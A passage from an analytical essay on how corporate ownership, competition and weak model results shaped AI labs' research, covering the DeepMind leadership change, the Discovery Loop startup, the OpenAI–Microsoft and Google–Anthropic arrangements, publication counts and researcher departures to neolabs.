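Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, thought the news hardly mattered because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day (*What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*). Reuters' interviews support him. Five people said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had handed off managing Gemini to deputies soon after it began in 2023. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Kavukcuoglu already had real authority, and Pichai then gave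 him formal authority as well.

But this also fits the engineers' description of a gradual loss. Until August, the lab's head was a founder who had declined commercial projects and whose reputation did not depend on Google's products. His successor is also Google's chief AI architect, so the same person now speaks for the lab and for the products that use its models. DeepMind still has its own leader, but a conflict between research and products is now less likely to reach Pichai.

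Researchers outside the Gemini project may have lost more. Some of the leaders who left in August had let their staff do work that had little to do with training Gemini, three people told Reuters. No rule protected that freedom after the leaders left, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to their teams.

On 30 September, eight weeks after the reorganisation, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model, according to 9to5Google. It restricted access at first, Business Today reported. Kavukcuoglu was already leading work on Gemini 4 in August, when Hassabis praised its progress in his farewell note. Most of the development must therefore have taken place under the old structure, so the release is weak evidence of whether the new one works better. Google had meanwhile shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, whose delays had started much of the criticism, according to the Taiwanese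 newspaper United Daily News.

### The founders of Discovery Loop

Pichai's memo said that Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat were leaving to start a company. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* pointed out that the new company's website listed two more founders, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Dean and Ghemawat had worked together since Google's early years on the software that lets thousands of machines work as one. Le had helped found Google Brain and spent years trying to automate the design of machine-learning models. Dean and Vinyals were Gemini's technical co-leads. Counting Shazeer, Gemini lost three of its leaders in about seven weeks.

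Discovery Loop wants to automate experiments. An AI system would propose an experiment, run it, study the results and use them to choose the next one, with thousands of these loops running at once. The company is starting with machine-learning research and will use the results to improve its own systems. After that it plans to work on engineering problems such as cheaper solar power and better medicines. Vinyals told Wired that today's models are not "super strong" at coming up with new ideas to try. If a shortage of good ideas limits research, running experiments faster will help much less than the founders hope.

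The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose written into its charter and the interests of the people it affects. Dean told the New York Times that the founders might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", which would be harder at a listed company like Google. The public purpose is difficult to enforce because, under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors strike this balance. Most of the people who can sue are therefore investors, who may prefer profits.

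Discovery Loop closed its first funding round on 2 December. The venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the $1.2 billion round, and Alphabet took part, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026). More than 200 individuals, including Yann LeCun, also invested. The company had 43 employees, so it had raised about $28 million per employee.

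Dean said that the company had run more than 5,000 automated loops, in which AI agents worked on its models and infrastructure. He also said that each employee was at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knew. The company did not publish the measurements behind this claim, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026), and it has not given a date for a product.

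### What rights Google has

Google has described itself as a founding investor in Discovery Loop and its cloud partner, and plans to work with the company on a research framework for machine-learning systems. Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures joined Discovery Loop's board, and there were no reports of a seat for Google. The announcements do not mention a licence to use the company's inventions or an option to buy it, although the private contracts could contain either.

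WSGR, the law firm that advised Discovery Loop, describes the computing deal as a long-term partnership for cloud and compute, but The Indian Express (2026) says that Google will supply computing power for one year. Google may have committed only to the first year, with both sides expecting to continue. It is also unclear whether Discovery Loop pays the normal price. If it pays less, Google is in effect investing more than its cash contribution, and may have received extra shares in return.

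The reported valuations put a rough limit on Alphabet's stake. In August, Discovery Loop was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion, according to a Business Insider report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. If it sold $1.2 billion of shares at a valuation of $10 billion, including the new money, Alphabet and the other investors would together own 12%. By September it was seeking money at a valuation of $50 billion, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*. At that valuation, $1.2 billion would buy 2.4%. The company has not disclosed the valuation it agreed in December.

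So the stake is unlikely to matter much to Alphabet as an investment. If Alphabet owned 3% of Discovery Loop and the company became worth $100 billion, the stake would be worth $3 billion. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 was up to $205 billion, or about $3 billion every five days.

Google's chips probably give it more influence over Discovery Loop than its shares do. At the price Google pays SpaceX, about $8,400 a month for each GPU, the entire $1.2 billion would rent roughly 12,000 GPUs for a year. Google rents about nine times as many from SpaceX alone. A company that wants to run thousands of experiments at once will need a generous supplier, and a supplier that can slow deliveries can put pressure on it. But Discovery Loop can also rent from Google's competitors, which a lab inside Google would need permission to do.

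### What a parent gains and gives up

Google could not have forced the four founders to stay. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, and investors were eager to back the founders. Google could either take a small share of their new company or have no share at all, so investing was sensible even if it would have preferred to keep them.

Suppose a research project costs $1 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of producing something worth $20 billion. Its expected value is $2 billion, so a parent that owns the whole project gains $1 billion on average. An investor that pays 5% of the cost for a 5% stake spends $50 million and gains $50 million on average. Even if independence somehow made success certain, the investor would gain $950 million, less than the owner's average gain.

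However, nine times out of ten the investor loses $50 million, while the owner loses $1 billion. The investor can also spend the other $950 million on something else, which is attractive to a company whose cash flow has just turned negative. The comparison also assumes that the owner would keep the team and finish the project. If it would probably have moved the researchers to Gemini halfway through, owning the project was worth less than calculated.

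Alphabet cannot reassign Discovery Loop's staff or cut its budget to help Gemini meet a deadline, a commitment the founders could not have had at Google. Robinson's theory of alliances explains part of this, but it concerns projects far from the company's main business, while Discovery Loop's first subject is close to the recursive self-improvement that Brin was promoting inside Google. Google now has an internal team working on ideas similar to those of an outside company it does not control.

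Google has also given up any exclusive claim on the results. Discovery Loop can sell its systems to OpenAI or Microsoft, and Google's early relationship may help it become a customer but won't necessarily keep others out. An owner would have full rights to a method that improved its models, and could keep it secret and use it without paying extra. For a company in close competition, this may be worth much more than a gain on its investment.

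### Microsoft and OpenAI

An investor can obtain some of an owner's benefits by contract, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. Before October 2025, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion in return for a share of the profits of OpenAI's commercial arm, which a non-profit board controlled. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products. Developers could get API access, which lets other software use the models, only through Microsoft's cloud or OpenAI's own service running on it. These rights were to end when OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI).

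The limits of Microsoft's control became obvious in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft only shortly before the public announcement. Microsoft had no vote and no right to be consulted. It offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, most of the staff threatened to accept, and he returned to OpenAI within days. Microsoft still had influence because its money and computers made the threat believable.

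On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of it, a stake then worth about $135 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit, kept the power to appoint the board. Microsoft's licence to the models and products would run until 2032 and cover systems developed after AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first.

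In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The new agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own, which the earlier one had restricted.

DeepMind's founders also negotiated a clause about AGI, in 2014, but it gave them little power once Google owned their company. OpenAI's clause was useful because Microsoft did not own OpenAI and could not rewrite the agreement alone. Microsoft had to offer something in return for a longer licence and a less one-sided test of AGI.

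Contracts between separate companies also change when the companies' interests change. In September 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-6 Astra model through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's, according to the launch announcement, so Microsoft had lost its exclusivity. Kahn reported in June that Microsoft had become alarmed at the power of OpenAI and Anthropic, especially over prices. It had introduced cheaper models of its own and was considering hosting DeepSeek's. An owner would not need these alternatives, because it could set the lab's prices itself.

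### Google and Anthropic

Google's stake in Anthropic came with far fewer rights than Microsoft's in OpenAI. Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could not own more than 15%, according to court documents that the New York Times reported on in March 2025. It had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send a board observer. Anthropic has raised much more money since then, so Google's percentage has probably changed.

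| | Google DeepMind | Discovery Loop | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent or investor | Google, as owner | Alphabet, as a small investor | Microsoft, on the terms of October 2025 | Google, on the terms reported in March 2025 |
| Share held | All of it | Undisclosed | About 27% | 14% |
| Who chooses the lab's head | Pichai | The company's board | A board that the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Anthropic's board |
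| Use of the lab's work | Google owns it | A joint research framework | A licence to models and products until 2032 | Google sells access through its cloud |
| Compute | Google decides how much | Google supplies the first year | OpenAI buys from Microsoft and others | Anthropic buys from Google and others |

Google earns money from Anthropic as a supplier as well as a shareholder. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. DeepMind therefore competes for chips with a paying customer that Google partly owns.

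## What happened to the research: publications, people and lines of work

Between 2022 and 2026 Google, Meta and SpaceX moved people and chips towards language models and coding tools. It is harder to tell how much other research they gave up, because none of them publishes a research budget by subject. Outsiders can count papers, track the people who leave, and see which subjects new companies take up. The evidence suggests Google and Meta now do less open, long-range research than before. But OpenAI, which no larger company controls, also gave up long-range work, and companies' share of conference papers was already falling before ChatGPT's release.

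### Counting papers

In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures Smith took from the search start-up Zeta Alpha. Only Meta and the rest of Google had more influence, so a change in publishing at two parent companies would affect much of the field.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted each lab's papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a free research database, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", and added papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. They split credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their number of authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

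| Institution | Citations per paper | Citations (thousands) | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 17.7 | 64 |
| Meta | 196 | 12.6 | 64 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 8.1 | 62 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 72 | 69.5 | 969 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 12.0 | 369 |
| Six American universities | 22 | 78.9 | 3,578 |

The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google. Strauss and colleagues thought that the company might be keeping results from its competitors and that DeepMind's move from pure research to building Gemini probably contributed. But Microsoft and three of the universities (Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington) also published noticeably less. Those universities have no parent company and don't sell chatbots, so part of the fall probably has another cause. For example, databases can take months to add new papers, and OpenAlex may not yet have included all those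 from 2024.

The count has other gaps. It combines DeepMind with the rest of Google, so we cannot tell which of them published less. The researchers did not collect papers from Meta's website, and Meta's total is almost certainly far too low. The data also omit about 13,000 citations of one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training models to follow instructions. Most importantly, the search for language-model terms misses much of the work that a parent is most likely to cut, such as research on games or robotics.

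Two studies of conference papers across AI found that the share with company authors or funding peaked before ChatGPT. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one author from a company peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at which funders researchers thanked in papers from ten conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

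Neither fall proves that companies did less research. The five conferences in Coakley and colleagues' study published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so companies could have published more each year and still lost share. Gnewuch and Ruas suggested that large technology companies were turning to their own channels. Their method may also miss papers by a company's own staff, who have little reason to thank their employer. Coakley and colleagues found that since 2018 papers with company authors have tended to describe their methods and data more fully than university papers. They suggested that companies may now submit mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage.

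*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that Google Research had published more papers with universities than any other company in computer vision (950) and in language processing (808). These totals cover many years, so they do not show whether Google has recently cut back.

### DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). According to the report, DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One current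 researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers now.

An embargo can make a lab look less productive than it is. Suppose a lab writes 100 strategic papers a year, spread evenly, and introduces a six-month embargo on 1 January. None of the new papers appears until July, so the lab publishes 50 that year and 100 in every later year, even though it wrote 100 every year. Only a count that covers several years after the change can distinguish a delay from a loss, and Strauss and colleagues' data end in March 2025.

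Selective publication would do more lasting harm. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the lab held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. This would give outsiders a misleading picture of both companies' models, which a later rise in the number of papers would not correct.

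DeepMind did not deny that its rules had changed. According to a blog post by Berkowitz, it argued that the rules saved researchers from wasting effort on papers they could not publish, and said it still published hundreds of papers a year. Strauss and colleagues' figures are consistent with that claim, showing about 185 Google papers a year on generative AI alone. The allegation about selective publication rests on anonymous sources, but it seems well established that the rules became stricter.

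Independence from a parent has not made labs more open. OpenAI, a much smaller organisation, averaged about 12 papers a year in the same count, and by 2023 it had stopped publishing the details of its leading models. DeepMind's rules brought it closer to its independent competitors' practice. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's work on corporate science would predict less openness from any company whose rivals use its results, whoever owns it.

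### Where the researchers went

Most systematic evidence on researchers' careers concerns moves from universities to companies. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study that found a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions went into industry. Evidence on moves between AI labs comes mainly from counts of start-up founders and reports on particular teams.

The AlphaFold team is the best-documented example. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken it up. Most of the original authors had moved to other projects over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some of those who stayed now work on Gemini, and others on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics. A few went to Isomorphic Labs.

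The departures attracted attention because they included John Jumper, but the rate was low for a technology company. If a quarter of the authors left in the five years after DeepMind published its main AlphaFold paper in 2021, about 5.6% left each year. The reassignments changed the team's research much more, but a count of departures doesn't include them.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science, told the Financial Times that for nine years the lab had organised this research around grand challenges with concrete goals, but that "the strategy has evolved". The lab now also builds Gemini-based systems to help scientists and eventually automate part of their work.

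There is a reasonable case for breaking up the AlphaFold team. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, reported that AlphaFold had largely accomplished what DeepMind built it to do and that outside researchers were already carrying the work forward. Fusion and genomics are also long-range subjects. But this does not explain why Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler, two of Google's leading protein scientists, moved from biology to the commercial problem of improving Google's coding models. Both later left for Anthropic.

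Other researchers have started companies. The press calls many of these neolabs, meaning new independent AI research companies, usually with founders from a large lab or a university. According to Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist counted 29 that had started over two years and raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% of the 29, or at most ten, had released anything commercial. One neolab, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had reportedly raised $8 billion, about a third of the total if The Economist counted all of it.

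Radical Ventures, the venture capital firm that co-led Discovery Loop's funding round, gives higher figures: more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years. Its figures cover a longer period, and people disagree about which companies are neolabs. Even the higher total is only a little over half of the $72 billion that Meta put into AI in 2025.

Radical Ventures also counted more than 40 neolab founders from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. Google may have made DeepMind a frustrating place for ambitious researchers, but DeepMind is also older than OpenAI and Anthropic and has had more time to produce former employees. Founders per thousand staff would be a fairer comparison, but Radical Ventures does not give that figure. The firm also invests in neolabs, so it benefits when people think the best researchers are leaving the large labs.

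People also move back. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025. By the following January, one co-founder had gone to Meta, and two more were returning to OpenAI with another member of the founding team. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, thought that pay, compute and uncertainty about the company's products could all have contributed. A former OpenAI researcher told them that people left mostly for money. The three who returned to OpenAI joined the part that makes products, so they may have wanted more applied work than an independent lab offered.

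A neolab without customers can use nearly all its chips for research, as Kahn and Goldman pointed out, whereas a large lab must also serve its users. But the large labs buy so many chips that suppliers put them first. Researchers who leave a parent company to escape internal competition for compute therefore have to compete with the large labs for chips. The exits also made investors question founders more closely, according to Low (2026).

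### What the new companies took up

Investors often argue that neolabs do the work that large labs have abandoned. *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (in.gr, 2026), a Greek summary of a CNBC report, quotes several of them. Alexander Joël-Carbonell of HV Capital said that commercial pressure at large labs limits researchers' freedom, particularly outside large language models. Investors in neolabs stand to gain from this argument, but it fits some subjects well.

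World models are the clearest case, because Yann LeCun left Meta to work on them at AMI Labs. But Google DeepMind released its own world model, Genie 3, in August 2025, so not every large company gave up the subject. The new companies also did not all come from a parent that had lost interest. Palazzolo and Hornstein, in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*, mention AMI alongside World Labs, whose founder, Fei-Fei Li, is a Stanford professor.

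DeepMind's early work on games has also partly moved outside the company. Its best-known systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind those systems, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Investors valued it at $5 billion by September 2026, when it announced six senior recruits from DeepMind and elsewhere. The large labs still use reinforcement learning to improve language models, but they have largely set aside the idea that a system should learn mainly from its own experience instead of starting from human writing.

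Several neolabs are working on alternatives to the usual language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Inception Labs uses diffusion models, which draft a whole block of text and then refine it, and could therefore answer much faster. Logical Intelligence uses energy-based models, which score possible solutions against a set of constraints and search for the best, and could suit problems whose answers must satisfy strict rules. Both descriptions come from Radical Ventures. Neither company has shown that its method works better than a leading language model across a wide range of tasks.

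Large companies sometimes fund this work by investing in outside companies. Flapping Airplanes, founded by a former Stanford doctoral student, is developing a new way to train AI models. It raised $180 million in January 2026 from investors that included GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm (Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*). This gives Alphabet a small stake in the research without using DeepMind's researchers or chips, much as it has with Discovery Loop.

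A start-up can rescue a project that a parent company has cut. Meta disbanded its protein-modelling team in 2023, which delayed the work, but members of the team founded EvolutionaryScale and continued it. They raised over $142 million from investors including Amazon and Nvidia's venture arm, and released ESM3, a model trained on nearly four billion proteins (Fortune (2024)). The team was lucky in its subject, since drug companies are likely customers for protein models and investors can see how the research might make money.

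The argument works less well for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a neolab that gives its models away must find something else to sell. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build an open-weight model, and Meta kept its first Muse model closed the following spring. But DeepSeek and Alibaba had already given away many strong models, paid for with money from other businesses.

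Companies have also continued to do safety research. About 16% of the corporate papers in Strauss and colleagues' data concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the university papers. However, the companies concentrated on adjusting and testing models before release. Only 4% of all their papers covered areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues attributed the gap partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief among researchers that the main danger lies in the model itself. They found the same emphasis at Google and at Anthropic, which is independent, so ownership probably did not cause it.

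SSI describes safe superintelligence as its only goal and product, but the size of its funding is little evidence of what its researchers do. Neolabs are also badly placed to study the harm AI systems cause in everyday use, because most lack a widely used product and the companies that have one control its usage records. No one seems to have taken up this work on a large scale.

### Independent labs cut research too

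In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. This amount was fixed, so the team's share would fall to 5% if OpenAI's compute quadrupled.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had lost out to products. According to Verdict, Sutskever left over the company's commercial direction. He then founded SSI. OpenAI has not published how much of the promised compute the team received.

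While OpenAI was a small research organisation, it had few uses for its money besides research, which Mathews and Robinson saw as an advantage of independent companies. Once it had ChatGPT, it could also use every chip for that product. OpenAI's employees were no more able to enforce its promises than DeepMind's researchers were to enforce Alphabet's. The commitment problem therefore depends less on having a parent than on having a product that competes with research for resources.

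Independent labs also have to satisfy investors, who can refuse to fund them. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and was testing advertisements to show that it could earn a steady income before listing its shares, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). A lab with losses that large needs to raise money often.

DeepMind would have faced a similar problem if it had left Google. Hassabis and Suleyman got Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a separation, according to Axios, which cited Mallaby's biography. DeepMind spent about $1.7 billion in 2021, so at that rate the pledge would have lasted around seven months. DeepMind would then have needed other investors or customers, and either could have pressed it to make products.

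H Company, which former DeepMind employees helped found in France in 2023, may show how quickly investors can put pressure on a lab. It raised $220 million in 2024, and three of its five co-founders then left, citing "operational differences". Verdict reported, without naming a source, that people thought investors had too much control over the company's direction. Because the cause of the departures is unclear, H Company is only weak evidence that investors can be as demanding as parent companies.

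### Ownership, competition or weak results

Ownership does not seem to be the main reason labs cut long-range research, since independent labs made similar cuts over the same years. OpenAI dissolved a long-range team without having a parent company, and according to a former employee, xAI let its safety team go while Musk ran the lab as a separate company. Google had the steepest fall in papers and DeepMind produced the most neolab founders, which could suggest that labs inside larger companies cut more. But Google started with far more papers than anyone else, and DeepMind has had more time to lose people. Ownership may still affect how much a lab cuts, particularly where the parent has many other uses for its chips.

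Competition explains the direction of these changes better than ownership does. After ChatGPT's release, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shifted resources to commercial language models, although they had very different owners. In 2026 SpaceX and OpenAI both cut video generation, at Grok Imagine and Sora, as they competed over coding tools. *哈萨比斯过河拆桥？* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), described the break-up of the AlphaFold team as part of a wider trend, in which ByteDance and others were also changing the role of their AI-for-science teams.

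Competition does not explain everything. Companies' share of conference papers began to fall before ChatGPT was released, although large companies may already have been competing over language models. DeepSeek faced the same competitors but kept giving its models away. Competition also cannot explain why Google reorganised its labs in 2023 while Meta left FAIR's leaders in place until 2025.

Weak results explain the timing of several changes. Meta reorganised after Llama 4 disappointed, and Google gave Kavukcuoglu control of DeepMind after Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three deadlines. Kahn (2026) reported in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that DeepMind's models had lost their top places on the leaderboards by June 2026.

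The teams that lost people or resources were often not the ones with weak results. AlphaFold had won its creators a Nobel Prize. According to LeCun, FAIR had little to do with Llama after the first version. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its place while ChatGPT led the market. When a model disappoints, executives seem to move resources to it from the work furthest from it, however good that work is. Stein's idea of winner-picking describes this well, since headquarters compares what each use of the money might earn next, not what each team has achieved.

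The most plausible explanation combines the last two. Competition determined which research seemed valuable, and executives often acted when a model turned out to be weak. There is much less evidence that the cuts were deeper because a larger company owned the lab.

### Data that could settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of each lab's compute that goes to research with no planned product, recorded yearly for both independent labs and labs with parents. Suppose this share fell from 40% to 15% at labs with parents and from 30% to 15% at independent labs. If both groups faced the same competition, competition would explain about 15 points of the 25-point fall at labs with parents, and ownership could explain at most the other 10. Without data on the independent labs, an observer might attribute the whole fall to the parents.

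Changes of ownership would be a stronger test, because they let us compare the same lab before and after. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 is an obvious candidate, but Musk controlled both companies and several of xAI's founders had already left. Researchers could also copy Seru's method and compare labs that sold themselves with labs whose sales fell through. Meta tried to buy SSI and Thinking Machines, according to Verdict, and hired a co-founder from each after they refused. But founders who expect to succeed alone are more likely to turn down an offer, which would make independence look better for research than it is.

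To test whether weak results explain these moves, one would have to compare what happened to teams far from model development after good and bad model releases. If Google moved people out of fusion or biology after a successful Gemini release as well as after a failed one, poor results would not be the cause. The comparison would need internal transfer records, because departure announcements would not show such moves.

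Publication records would need to show when the researchers finished each paper and when the lab allowed it to be published, and to list the papers that never were. Staff records would need to show how many people could have left, and what those who did leave worked on afterwards. Zeki Data's figures on technical staff could supply some of this.

Even complete records would cover only the companies that have trained frontier models, perhaps a dozen. These companies watch and imitate one another, so a change at one can cause a change at another. A study of AI labs could narrow the range of plausible answers but not match the precision of Seru's work on mergers, which drew on many separate deals in many industries.
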